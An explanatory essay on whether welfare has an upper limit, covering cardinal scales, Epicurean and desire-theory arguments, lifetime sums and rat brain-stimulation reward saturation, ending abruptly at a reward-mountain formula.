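# Is welfare bounded above, and why does it matter for AI objectives?

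## What would it mean for welfare to have an upper limit?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well things go for someone. It concerns what is good for that individual, as opposed to what is beautiful, deserved or useful to others. People compare welfare when they judge that one neighbour is better off than another or that this year went better than the last. Welfare is bounded above if there is a finite level that nobody's welfare can exceed. If there is no such level, then for any life or any moment, however good, a much better one is possible.

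Neurologists at a hospital in Geneva were preparing a 51-year-old man for epilepsy surgery and passed small currents through electrodes in his brain. *Insular Stimulation Produces Mental Clarity and Bliss* (Nencha, Spinelli and colleagues, 2022) describes the effects of stimulating one pair of contacts in the anterior insula, a region of cortex that processes signals from inside the body. The man noticed nothing up to 1.5 milliamperes. At 2 his trunk tingled, and at 2.5 he had a slight feeling of falling into a void. At 2.7 to 3 milliamperes, three seconds of current repeatedly brought on bliss, and he felt liberated, without limits, and connected with everything around him. *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation* (Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, 2026) adds three more patients, one of whom felt as if she were with her daughter in a meadow full of flowers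 on a summer day.

Suppose the doctors could go on, with a stronger current, a better spot, eventually a differently built brain. Would the bliss keep growing? Nencha and colleagues report no effects above 3 milliamperes at those contacts, so the case leaves this open even for the one man. Nor would asking him settle it. On a standard questionnaire for mystical experiences he scored 30 out of 30 for transcendence of time and space, and had that feeling been twice as strong he would have scored 30 again. (For positive mood he scored only 19 out of 30, which is a reason not to treat his episode as the top of anything.)

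### What there could be more of

"More welfare" means something different on each of the three main theories of welfare. On simple hedonism, as Heathwood (2010) describes it in *Welfare*, a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration, and a life's value depends on its balance of pleasure over pain, so more welfare means stronger or longer pleasure, or less pain. On a desire theory, welfare is getting what one wants, whether or not one feels satisfied, so more welfare means that more wants, or stronger ones, are fulfilled. Objective list theories name several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, that benefit people regardless of what they want, and more welfare means more of these goods. Heathwood points out that adding them up requires a single scale for, say, a piece of knowledge and an extra day of freedom, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about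 how the two compare.

What a limit would mean depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, it would have to be a limit on how intense pleasure gets or how long it lasts. On a desire theory, a person with few wants, all of them fulfilled, might already be at the limit, unless acquiring and fulfilling new wants counts as a gain. Derek Parfit's example of addiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* retells, makes it hard to accept that it does. A free drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose fulfils. If fulfilled wants add up, the addict becomes better off every day that the supply lasts. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge, that good has no obvious limit either.

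Brain science and the study of sensation bear mostly on experiential welfare, which is how good or bad a subject's experiences are for that subject. Hedonists think welfare consists entirely of this, while everyone else thinks it is only a part. Non-hedonists could therefore accept a proof that experiential welfare has an upper limit and still think that a life could keep getting better in other ways. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Momentary welfare is how well off a subject is at a time, and a subject's welfare range is the distance between the worst and best momentary welfare it can have.

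### Finite, bounded, and reached

Welfare can always be finite without being bounded above. Each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on is finite, but no finite number is larger than all of them. Similarly, there could be no limit to how high welfare can go, even if nobody is ever infinitely well off. Welfare could also be bounded above without having a maximum. The numbers 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which keep increasing but never reach 1. Someone whose welfare followed this sequence could improve forever, but once it reached 0.99, all later improvements would add up to no more than 0.01. A mind with a best possible state is different because it can reach its maximum welfare and stay there.

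An upper limit on welfare could apply to a single mind as it is built, to all humans, to all minds that the laws of physics permit, or to all conceivable minds. A single mind's ceiling is the highest level of welfare it can reach. A limit for all conceivable minds would also apply to the narrower groups, but a limit for a narrower group might not apply to a wider one. Even if every mind had a ceiling, there might be no limit across all minds, since the first mind's ceiling could be 1, the second's 2, and so on without end. The Geneva case, and brain recordings generally, can at best provide evidence about humans. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda in philosophy, treats questions about the wider scopes as open, including whether a honey bee's range of feeling is only a fraction of the human one and whether digital minds might reach superhuman levels.

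### Why a bound needs a scale with meaningful distances

Ranking a mind's possible states is enough to determine whether it has a best one, meaning a state that no other state beats. If there is no best state, a ranking can't show whether welfare is bounded. The sequences 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and 1, 2, 3, 4, … both rise forever with no last member, so they are the same as rankings, even though only the first is bounded. Distinguishing them requires knowing the sizes of the steps.

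The point is general. Let u be a measure of welfare that starts at 0 and has no upper limit, and replace every value by u/(1 + u):

| u | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/(1 + u) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The new measure rises whenever the old one does, so the two rank every pair of outcomes identically. Yet the values in the lower row never reach 1, while those in the upper row have no limit. If rankings are all there is to welfare, neither row is more accurate than the other, and the question of whether welfare is bounded has no answer. The exception is if there is a best state, because welfare is then bounded on any scale of real numbers.

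Asking whether welfare has an upper limit requires a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that such a scale, u, may be replaced only by a·u + b, where a is positive. This changes the unit and the starting point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it can't add or remove an upper limit. If u never exceeds some number M, then a·u + b never exceeds a·M + b, and if u has no upper limit, neither does a·u + b. Squeezing the scale by replacing u with u/(1 + u) breaks the rule, because it shrinks the step from 9 to 99 far more than the step from 0 to 1.

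### What could fix the scale

We therefore need a way to decide which steps in welfare are equal. The obvious candidate is felt intensity, which people already rate from 0 to 10. Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues note in *Improving numerical measures of human feelings* (2025) that critics say such ratings lack an objective foundation, while defenders reply that they work well enough in practice. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), researchers at the Qualia Research Institute and the University of Derby object that a 0-to-10 scale implicitly limits the most intense experience to ten times the intensity of the mildest, when they suspect the factor is a hundred or more. Intensity may also have more than one component. Soland, in *Pain Intensities*, cites an experiment in which hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant a pain was independently of how strong the sensation was.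 Unpleasantness is presumably what counts for welfare. The strength of the stimulus is also a poor measure of the strength of the feeling, since the woman in the meadow needed at most 1.5 milliamperes, a current at which the man in Geneva felt nothing.

Another approach is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a subject can reliably detect, and to treat each as one unit.

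Another approach is to trade intensity against time. Suppose someone is indifferent between ten minutes of an intense pleasure and fifty minutes of a mild one. If every minute counts equally, the intense pleasure is five times as good as the mild one while it lasts. Momentary welfare is then bounded above if there is a single number of mild minutes, perhaps an enormous one, that would be at least as good as one minute of any experience. These exchange rates are hard to find. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton of the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates animal suffering, record how long an animal spends in each of four intensities of pain, but they grant that this is not yet a single measure of suffering. Some people may have no exchange rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul that must choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely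 sentient oyster, which can be as long as the soul likes. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

Choices under risk offer the last route, and it runs through a theory that matters well beyond measurement. Expected utility theory concerns an agent who must choose without knowing how things will turn out. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility. Multiply each utility by the probability of that outcome and add up the products:

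EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The theory's advice is to pick the option with the highest total. The numbers come from the agent's utility function, which can be inferred from her preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that she would find exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this works when the agent meets four conditions. She must be able to compare any two lotteries. Her preferences must not run in circles. For any three options, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. And her preference between two lotteries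 must not change when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, and her utility function is fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point, which makes it a cardinal scale.

Utility in this sense is a cardinal scale of how an agent weighs outcomes against each other under risk, which may or may not match how good the outcomes feel. Two travellers could give identical answers even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option.

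This mismatch affects whether welfare counts as bounded. Suppose time trade-offs place three experiences at 0, 3 and 9 on the upper row of the table, and someone can have either the experience at 3 for certain or a fair coin toss between those at 9 and 0. If the same numbers describe her choices under risk, she should choose the toss, since its expected value is 4.5. Suppose instead that she takes the sure 3 and keeps choosing as the lower row predicts, where the sure option has a value of 0.75 and the toss has an expected value of 0.45. Then her welfare has no limit when measured by time trade-offs and a limit of 1 when measured by choices under risk, and she has made no mistake. Anyone who claims that welfare is bounded, or that it is unbounded, therefore needs to explain which scale is the right one.

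Some philosophers think that no scale is right because intensity is not a quantity. They imagine three pleasures, A, B and C, each slightly stronger than the last. A subject cannot tell A from B in intensity, or B from C, but can tell A from C. If pleasures that feel equally intense must get the same number, then A and B get the same number, as do B and C. So A and C must also get the same number, although they feel different. Duration avoids this problem because a clock can show, at least roughly, when an experience begins and ends, while no similar instrument exists for intensity.

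Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, defends the view that intensity is a quantity. He thinks that several arguments against quantities of pleasure confuse whether a quantity exists with whether we can measure it reliably. Applied to the three pleasures, the reply would be that A and B do differ, but by less than the subject can detect. It is odd, though, to believe that two pleasures feel different in a way that the person feeling them cannot feel. Klocksiem also argues that it is sometimes rational to be indifferent between a brief, intense pleasure and a long, mellow one. Duration is plainly a quantity, and it is hard to see how the two pleasures could balance if intensity were not one too. This argument seems fair wherever people would trade intensity against duration at some rate, but weaker in cases like the oyster's. If the sceptics are right after all,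 it makes no sense to talk of bounds on intensity, but one can still ask whether some experience is so good that no other is noticeably better.

### Totals

For one individual's welfare to have a limit, only differences in that welfare need to be meaningful. Adding up the welfare of many individuals, as much of moral philosophy does, requires more. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, and holds that the right act is the one that maximises this sum (or, under risk, its expected value). V is an example of a value function, which gives the goodness of a whole outcome for everyone together. Despite the names, expected utility theory is not a branch of utilitarianism, since an egoist or a miser can also maximise expected utility. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *utility function* also warns against confusing the two.

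In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) examines what adding up welfare presupposes. Lengths can be added because two rods laid end to end have a combined length. Two objects at 2 °C do not have a "sum of temperatures" of 4 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. A sum of welfare requires a real zero, so that adding a person raises the total if her welfare is above zero and lowers it if her welfare is below. It also requires some equivalent of laying rods end to end. Nebel tries several candidates, such as joining lives in sequence, and finds that each requires controversial assumptions about what is good. He leaves open whether the sum exists. Finding the zero is also hard in practice. Social scientists sometimes use the midpoint of a survey ladder, but the Global Priorities Institute cites reasons to think that people put the boundary of a life worth living well below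 the midpoint.

### Five places where a limit may sit

With these pieces one can say where a limit might be.

| Place | What would have the limit | What a limit there might look like |
|---|---|---|
| The report | the score a person gives | 30 out of 30 on a questionnaire |
| The moment | how well off a subject is at a time | pleasure levels off while the current goes on rising |
| The life | lifetime welfare, how good a whole life is for the one who lives it | extra centuries add less and less |
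| The world | the value function | extra happy people add less and less |
| The choice | the utility function | an agent stops caring much about larger prizes |

The man in Geneva showed how reported welfare can be limited, since he could have felt more and given the same score. Now suppose that nobody can gain more than 10 units of welfare in an hour. This limits welfare at each moment, but a life of h hours can hold up to 10h units, so if lives can be of any length, the welfare in a life has no limit. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. *All's Well That Ends Well?* calls this assumption atomism and rejects it in favour of a view on which the end of a life counts for more than it adds to that sum.

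If lives are also capped at a million hours, about 114 years, no life can exceed 10 million units. But a world with N such lives can contain 10 million times N units, so the total has no upper limit if N can grow without end. A total utilitarian who accepts both caps therefore still has an unbounded value function. Some other value functions level off as happy lives are added, so the value of the world can have a limit even if the welfare of a single life has none.

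Finally, an agent could rank worlds by the same unbounded total V but choose under risk with the utility function V/(V + 10 million). A world with one of these best possible lives has a utility of 0.5, a world with nine has 0.9, and a world with ninety-nine has 0.99. Some philosophers favour a bounded utility function to avoid fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. An agent can use such a function while believing that there is no limit to how good a life or a world can be.

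## Do philosophical arguments set a limit to how good a moment or a life can be?

Epicurus, a hedonist who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought that pleasure has a maximum and that this maximum is easy to reach. If he was right, there is a best state, so momentary pleasure is bounded above on any scale.

### Pleasure as the absence of pain

Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, puts the limit of pleasure at the removal of all pain. Once the pain of want has gone, he adds, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. He has mental trouble in mind as well, and in *Epicurus’ Letter to Menoeceus* he defines pleasure as the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul. Some of the reasoning survives in *De Finibus*, a critical dialogue that the Roman statesman Cicero wrote in 45 BC. A passage that the website EpicureanFriends reproduces goes roughly like this:

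1. Anyone who is conscious of their own condition is either in pleasure or in pain, with no state in between.
2. So someone who has no pain at all is in a state of pleasure.
3. That state is the greatest pleasure possible.

Epicurus's conclusion needs a further premise, that the amount of pleasure is simply the amount of pain that has gone. If that is true, pleasure must stop growing when pain reaches zero. Without that premise, pleasure could keep growing after all pain has gone, just as everyone is either in debt or out of it, but people who are out of debt can still get richer.

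His evidence for this is mostly about food. He writes in the letter that plain food pleases as much as a costly diet once hunger has gone. The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and Cicero held that being free of pain is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Cicero also objected to Epicurus' remark about variation. In *De Finibus*, he asks what the "variety" is supposed to be when someone who isn't hungry eats something delicious, if the taste leaves their pleasure no greater than before. *Is poikilia the spice of life?* (2007), a blog post about the Greek word for variety, distinguishes two possible answers: the variety may lie in how the pleasures feel, or only in what causes the painlessness. If it lies only in the causes, bread and a banquet produce the same feeling, which is hard to believe. If the variety is felt,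 an Epicurean could say that the feeling changes without becoming more pleasant, like a lamp that changes colour at full brightness. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, reads Epicurus somewhat this way, treating sweet smells as unnecessary extras that may accompany the painless state. This view is coherent, but anyone who prefers the smell to no smell, purely for how it feels, has a fair reason to say that it feels better.

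### Undisturbed experience

Knutsson (2022) defends a more careful version without taking a stand on what pleasure is. He claims that no experience feels better than one completely free of disturbance. He lists more than a hundred disturbances, including boredom, longing, effort, shame, and any feeling that something ought to be better.

The obvious reply is a counterexample from Tim O'Keefe, whose introduction to Epicureanism Knutsson quotes. O'Keefe imagines that he is hydrated, full and warm when somebody offers him a small chocolate bon-bon. He greatly enjoys it, so he seems to feel more pleasure than before. Knutsson answers that a person can be hydrated, full and warm and still be restless, worried about work, or too hot in his shoes, and that the chocolate may feel good because it displaces such disturbances. A real counterexample would need someone with no disturbance at all to begin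 with, and Knutsson doubts that anyone can point to such a person.

The evidence here is a handful of personal reports. Knutsson finds some discomfort whenever he attends to his own experience, and so does Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher. Thisdell has also tried 5-MeO-DMT, a drug reputed to produce some of the best states people can have, and reports that it felt no better than the closest he has come to being undisturbed. Another person told Knutsson that he sometimes notices no disturbance while meditating. Knutsson suspects that people like this overlook some disturbance, as they might stop hearing a constant noise. He may be right, but if nobody has ever been undisturbed, nobody can report from experience that eating chocolate feels no better than that state.

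A correspondent of Knutsson's offered an argument that doesn't require finding an undisturbed person. If two experiences contain the same single disturbance and one also includes the taste of a pleasant dessert, that one presumably feels better. The correspondent suggests that the dessert should still make a difference once the disturbance is removed from both. Knutsson replies that a taste that relieves no boredom, craving or sadness plausibly adds nothing. He relies partly on introspection, finding nothing in sweet tastes or warm feelings that would lift an experience above the undisturbed level. Aaron Smuts, whom he quotes, looks at the same sort of experience and finds a "warm hum" that simply feels good, and it is hard to know what would settle the disagreement.

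Knutsson also sketches a direct argument, which he does not defend. If one experience feels better than another, the argument goes, the lesser one must lack something, so it is in some way dissatisfactory and therefore not undisturbed. But an experience that lacks something need not be dissatisfactory, because a person can lack something without missing it, as someone who has never heard of chocolate lacks the taste of it.

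The strongest objection to the claim seems to be one that compares gaps in welfare. When people look for disturbance and find none, any that remains is presumably slight, while the best moments of their lives seem much better than that calm state. If so, the best moments lie above the undisturbed level. Knutsson replies that hidden discontent need not be slight, and that comparing gaps requires more than a ranking. That comparison does require a cardinal scale. But if there is no best state, asking whether welfare is bounded requires one too, and the two sides disagree about whether there is a best state. Knutsson set out to show only that the idea is not easy to refute. He does show that, but accepting the idea would require a separate reason.

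### Always a little more

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates divides things into those that have a limit and those that do not. Hotter and colder are unlimited, he argues, because if they came to an end, so would the "more and less" that is part of their nature. Philebus, who champions pleasure, puts it in the same class. He thinks pleasure could not be the absolute good unless it were infinite in number and degree. Socrates replies that pain is unlimited too, so being unlimited cannot be what makes pleasure good. But he still grants that pleasure is unlimited.

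Should he have? The argument is that pleasure admits of more and less, and that whatever admits of more and less has no end. Plato's own example shows what is wrong with the general principle. Nothing can be colder than about −273.15 °C, and although physicists can always cool a sample a little further, they never reach that temperature. So there can always be a colder state even though coldness has a limit. (On a logarithmic scale of temperature the numbers would fall forever, which is the problem of choosing a scale again.)

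A modern version starts from the thought that any pleasure could have been slightly stronger. If so, there is no strongest pleasure, and Epicurus is wrong that there is a best state. But if the improvements keep getting smaller, pleasure could still be bounded, as coldness is by absolute zero.

Repeated improvements rule out a bound only if they don't shrink too quickly. Suppose that for every possible pleasure there is another that is stronger by at least a fixed amount d, however small. Then n improvements add at least n·d, which exceeds any proposed limit M once n is larger than M/d. If d is 0.01 and M is 1,000, just over 100,000 improvements are enough. One could defend this premise by treating just noticeable differences as equal units, but otherwise it is hard to see what would justify confidence in it. People know from experience that a good cup of coffee could have been slightly better,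 but nobody has comparable experience of states near the upper limit of what a mind can feel, if there is one. For a human brain, the premise may be false.

### Having everything one wants

On a desire theory, someone who has everything she wants may already be at the limit, depending on how one measures desire satisfaction. In *Whole-Life Welfarism*, Bramble (2014) initially describes these theories as equating lifetime welfare with the extent to which one gets what one wants, which sounds like a proportion. But on the version he calls desire satisfactionism, lifetime welfare depends on the balance of satisfaction over frustration, which is an amount.

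Suppose Ann has 4 desires, all satisfied, and Ben has 40, of which 36 are satisfied and 4 frustrated, and all these desires are equally strong. Ann does better on the proportion of desires satisfied, with 100 per cent to Ben's 90, but Ben does better on the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, weighted by strength, with 32 to Ann's 4. The proportion cannot exceed 100 per cent, which Ann could have reached with a single trivial desire, such as for a cup of tea. The balance can rise without limit if new desires keep arriving and being satisfied, or if there is no limit to how strong a satisfied desire can be.

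Both ways of counting satisfied desires have awkward results. If welfare depends on the proportion of desires satisfied, people can perfect their lives by giving up most of what they want. If it depends on the balance of satisfied over unsatisfied desires, Parfit's addict gains something every morning. The Cyrenaics would have accepted the second result, since they advocated increasing one's desires and finding new ways to gratify them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epicurus answered that such pleasures depend on a lack, which is itself painful, and that multiplying desires makes the mind more agitated. He also thought that natural wants are easy to fill, while the wealth people merely imagine they need is always out of reach. This may be sound advice, but it doesn't show that welfare has a limit, because a desire satisfied the moment it arose would bring no painful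 wait.

Bramble suggests that the best desire theory may count only central desires about how one's life goes, and only those one would have if suitably informed. This probably excludes the addict's craving. Each person's welfare then has an upper limit, provided that her central desires are limited in number and strength. But a person who wants to raise a family has a lower limit than one who wants that just as much and also wants to cure a disease, and the theory doesn't restrict how many central desires a being could have or how strong they could be.

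### Knowledge and friendship in a life of pain

Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would need anything more if he spent his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he certainly would not. Socrates then points out that without memory or judgement, Protarchus would not know he was enjoying himself and would be living the life of a mollusc. On an objective-list theory, Protarchus does need more, such as knowledge and friendship.

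Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers these other goods in a life with plenty of knowledge, friendship and satisfied desire, but no pleasure and a great deal of pain. He finds it plausible that if a life has no pleasure and at least a certain finite amount of pain, P, then its welfare cannot exceed some finite level, L, no matter what else it contains.

So far this limits only miserable lives. But keeping the limit there while letting all other lives improve without end creates a problem. Suppose two pleasureless lives are exactly alike, except that one contains P and the other slightly less pain than P. Both are given the same extra knowledge, again and again. The life with P stays at or below L, while the other passes 10L, then 1,000L, and so on. A tiny difference in pain would then make an arbitrarily large difference in welfare. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. He doubts that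 making the threshold vague would help, because on two of the main theories of vagueness there is still a sharp cut-off somewhere, even if nobody can know, or no fact settles, where it is.

The jump disappears if the other goods have limits in every life, happy ones included. Pummer sees little hope in limiting how much of them there can be, since a being that lived long enough could pass any amount of knowledge by learning at an ordinary human pace. The limit would have to be on how much they count. He illustrates this with painless lives that each contain 100 units of pleasure, in which everything else together can add at most 1,000 units of welfare:

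| Units of goods other than pleasure | Welfare they add |
|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 999 |
| 500 | 999.99 |
| 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to the person's welfare, while going from 500 to 20 million adds only 0.009. Pummer also finds this implausible, and he treats the puzzle as an argument for hedonism, which avoids it.

The oddity arises only when a good keeps growing while its value hardly increases. A limit on how intense pleasure can get avoids it, because there is no further pleasure above the limit to ignore. Still, pluralists who share Pummer's judgement about the miserable life have a reason to cap what knowledge and friendship can contribute to good lives too. If pleasure over a whole life were also limited, lifetime welfare would be limited as well. Pluralists can avoid this cap by denying the judgement and saying that enough discoveries could make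 the miserable life as good as any. Pummer thinks the judgement is even harder to deny in a variant where the pain is severe and fills every moment.

### From moments to lives

If momentary welfare has a ceiling and a life is worth the sum of its parts, whether the total also has a ceiling depends on how much each further year adds. The table below compares three lives in which no year adds more than 10 units. In one, every year adds 10. In another, year t adds 10/t, so the second year adds 5 and the tenth adds 1. In the last, each year adds 90 per cent of what the previous year added.

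| Years lived | 10 every year | 10/t in year t | 10% less each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 29.3 | 65.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 51.9 | 99.997 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 74.9 | just under 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 143.9 | just under 100 |

The constant life's total eventually exceeds any given level. With additions that shrink by 10 per cent each year, the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 without reaching it. In the middle case, the yearly additions shrink towards zero, but the total still has no limit. Doubling the lifespan from n to 2n years always adds at least 5 units, because each of the n extra years contributes at least 10/(2n). Diminishing additions therefore bound a life's total only if they shrink quickly enough.

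The level of the ceiling on a moment's welfare also matters for how good a life can be. Thisdell would number experiences 0, −1, −2 and so on, with undisturbedness at 0. If that is the right scale, no life can total more than zero, however long it goes on. If the ceiling were even slightly above zero, the total for a life that stayed at it would keep growing with each year.

### Boredom

One reason to expect the additions to shrink is boredom. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) sets out an argument that Bernard Williams made in 1973 about Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who is 342 years old and tired of everything. Williams thinks a person must keep the same character to remain the same person. He argues that any one character suits only a finite range of experiences, so a long enough life will run through them all and become boring through repetition.

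If boredom reduces the welfare of every year after the 400th to zero or below, a person's lifetime welfare has an upper limit. If boredom only makes each year less good than the last, whether there is a limit depends on how fast the value falls. Greene replies that boredom need not set in, because repetition bores people only when they remember the earlier occasions. A diner with no memory of a previous visit can find the same table and meal exciting. Memories that fade slowly, as human memories already do, would keep a very long life interesting while still connecting each stage to the ones before and after it. Greene adds that some people seem content with a walk, a garden and a glass of wine every day, and that doctors already treat low mood with drugs without anyone thinking the patient has become a different person. Thomas Nagel could not imagine growing tired of life and wondered whether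 Williams was more easily bored than he was. As A. W. Moore remarked, the side people take may reflect temperament more than evidence.

Greene argues convincingly that boredom is not inevitable, but his argument does not show that lifetime welfare is unbounded. He imagines someone who, instead of dying at the end of an ordinary life, enters a machine that provides permanent euphoria. On a simple hedonist view, those extra years are immensely valuable. But he concedes in a note that one could accept all this and still think that more time eventually stops adding value, and he does not try to refute that view.

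### Does more time hold more pleasure?

Epicurus held a view of this kind. He wrote that unlimited and limited time contain equal pleasure if one measures the limits of pleasure by reason. *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life* connects this claim with the doctrines that follow it, which are about completeness. Epicurus says there that the flesh takes pleasure to be limitless, while a mind that understands the limit and has lost its fear of the future already has a complete life. On this reading, lifetime welfare is a level that more time at the maximum doesn't raise, so a ceiling on the moment is a ceiling on the life as well. If the claim were about total pleasure, it would look plainly mistaken, since a hundred painless years contain more painless days than ten. But the completeness reading seems to imply that one perfect day is as good a life as a perfect century, which few people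 would accept when choosing for themselves or their children.

Bramble offers a less drastic way for a hedonist to reject the sum. He compares how pleasurable a life is with how colourful a painting is. Extending a canvas of one or two drab colours makes it bigger but not more colourful, and he suggests that repeating exactly the same pleasure may likewise add nothing to how pleasurable a life is as a whole. That depends instead on the variety of pleasures in the life and how pleasant each is the first time. A perfect century could then easily be better than a perfect day. But if only finitely many kinds of pleasure are open to someone, and each has a greatest intensity, her lifetime welfare is bounded however long she lives. Forgetting past pleasures would not remove this bound, because a repeated pleasure still counts as a repetition even if it feels new.

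In a passage on EpicureanFriends, Cicero objects to this sort of view that if duration does not heighten pleasure, it does not heighten pain either. Bramble accepts something like this for short, mild headaches, and says that one more leaves a life no worse. It is very hard to accept for agony, because a second year of the same agony surely makes a life worse. Epicurus could reply that extreme pain never lasts long, but that is an empirical claim, and it is false for many patients with chronic illness. Those who think that a second year of the same bliss makes a life no better therefore have to explain why repetition matters for agony but not for bliss.

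## Does the brain's capacity for pleasure saturate?

A brain has a limited number of cells, and each can fire only so fast, so a person's momentary pleasure probably has a ceiling. We can't infer from this where the ceiling is or whether anyone has come near it. One way to look for it is to test for saturation, where an output levels off while the input keeps rising. The most detailed work on this is in rats, because experimenters can stimulate a rat's brain with stronger electrical currents than doctors would use on a patient.

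In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will work to send current through an electrode deep in their brains. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* reports that, to get this stimulation, rats have since run uphill over hurdles, crossed an electrified grid and given up their only daily chance to eat. Food loses its appeal once a rat is full, but the stimulation does not. So if the reward levels off as the stimulation gets stronger, fullness can't be the reason. "Reward" here means whatever makes the rat come back for more, which the rat may or may not enjoy.

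### How large is the reward?

To measure how rewarding brain stimulation is, experimenters can give a rat two levers that deliver it at unpredictable intervals, so that the rat divides its time between them. This works better than counting lever presses, because a rat can only press so fast. *Self-stimulating rats combine subjective reward magnitude and subjective reward rate multiplicatively* (1998) reports that rats divide their time according to the size of each reward multiplied by how often it comes. Suppose lever A delivers rewards four times as often as lever B, yet a rat spends equal time at both. Then one reward from B must be worth four from A. Experimenters can change how often A delivers rewards, adjust the stimulation on B until the rat's original preference returns, and calculate how much B's reward has grown or shrunk. This gives a scale with meaningful distances, at least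 for the rat's choices. The multiplication rule held even when one lever delivered rewards about ten times as often as the other.

The current comes in trains of brief pulses. More pulses per second make each neuron fire more often, while a stronger current makes more neurons fire. *Measuring the subjective magnitude of brain stimulation reward* (1991) used the two-lever method and found that reward follows a steep S-shaped curve as either increases. Up to half of its maximum, reward grew roughly as a power of the pulse frequency, with an exponent between 2 and 10. With an exponent of 2, ten per cent more pulses per second give 21 per cent more reward, and with an exponent of 10 they give 159 per cent more. In each rat, the exponent was the same for current as for frequency. This supports what Shizgal calls the counter model, in which the brain adds up the impulses that arrive in a given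 time. A hundred neurons firing ten times each then have the same effect as twenty firing fifty times.

*Effect of current on the maximum possible reward* (1991) found that half-second trains of electrical stimulation to rats' brains stopped becoming more rewarding at somewhere between 200 and 631 pulses per second. When the experimenters raised the current, the reward levelled off at a lower frequency and a higher level. The earlier plateau was therefore a limit for that electrode at that current, not the greatest reward the rats' brains could produce.

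If the brain's counter had one fixed maximum and always reached it, a stronger current would bring the rat to the same plateau at a lower frequency. One explanation for the higher plateau at stronger currents is that a weak current reaches too few neurons to bring the counter to its maximum, however fast they fire. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, put the neurons' limit at about 343 impulses per second. Suppose, for illustration, that no neuron can fire faster than this and that reward equals 100·X³/(X³ + 50,000³), where X is the total number of impulses per second.

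| Neurons reached | Most impulses per second | Highest possible reward | Pulses per second that give 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34,300 | 24 | 328 |
| 200 | 68,600 | 72 | 307 |
| 400 | 137,200 | 95 | 228 |
| 800 | 274,400 | 99 | 128 |

Reaching more neurons raises the plateau and makes it begin at a lower frequency, as happened in the rats. But the plateaus approach 100, so once the counter is nearly full, adding neurons makes little difference. The illustration is too simple in at least one respect, because some of the 1991 plateaus did not begin until 631 pulses per second, well above the limit that Breton and colleagues give.

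Another possibility is that a stronger current reaches additional circuits, each with its own maximum. Breton and colleagues compared trains lasting a quarter of a second with trains lasting a second, and in three of their six rats the results did not fit a single counter. If the maxima add up, the plateau would keep rising until there were no more circuits to reach. But they may not add up. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) argue in *Dopamine and Beyond* that at least two populations of neurons carry reward signals that eventually converge on a shared pathway, which could have its own maximum. Since an electrode excites only the neurons near its tip, a rat's overall maximum remains unknown.

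Past a certain duration, rats are also indifferent between a longer and a shorter train of the same strength. This resembles Epicurus's claim that more time holds no more pleasure, but Shizgal suggests that the rats choose by a memory that keeps only a sample of the experience, such as its peak. People's memories can work similarly. In one study of colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 67 minutes, patients' later judgments of how bad the procedure was depended on the worst pain and the pain at the end, and were unrelated to how long it lasted. So a second minute of stimulation could be as good for a rat as the first without affecting its choices.

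### Sensitivity and gain

Suppose a drug makes a rat work harder for weak stimulation. Each impulse may now count for more, so that fewer pulses produce the same reward. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010), in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act*, call this an increase in sensitivity. The drug may instead have increased every reward, including the largest possible one, which they call an increase in gain. Or pressing the lever may feel like less effort. Of these three changes, only a change in gain would change the largest possible reward.

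A graph of work against pulse frequency can look the same in all of these cases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also varied the price of a reward, which was the number of seconds the rat had to hold the lever down to get it. They plotted the share of its time that the rat spent working against both frequency and price, and called the resulting surface the reward mountain. If we let that share run from 0 to 1, the basic model is:

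R = Fᵍ/(Fᵍ + Hᵍ)

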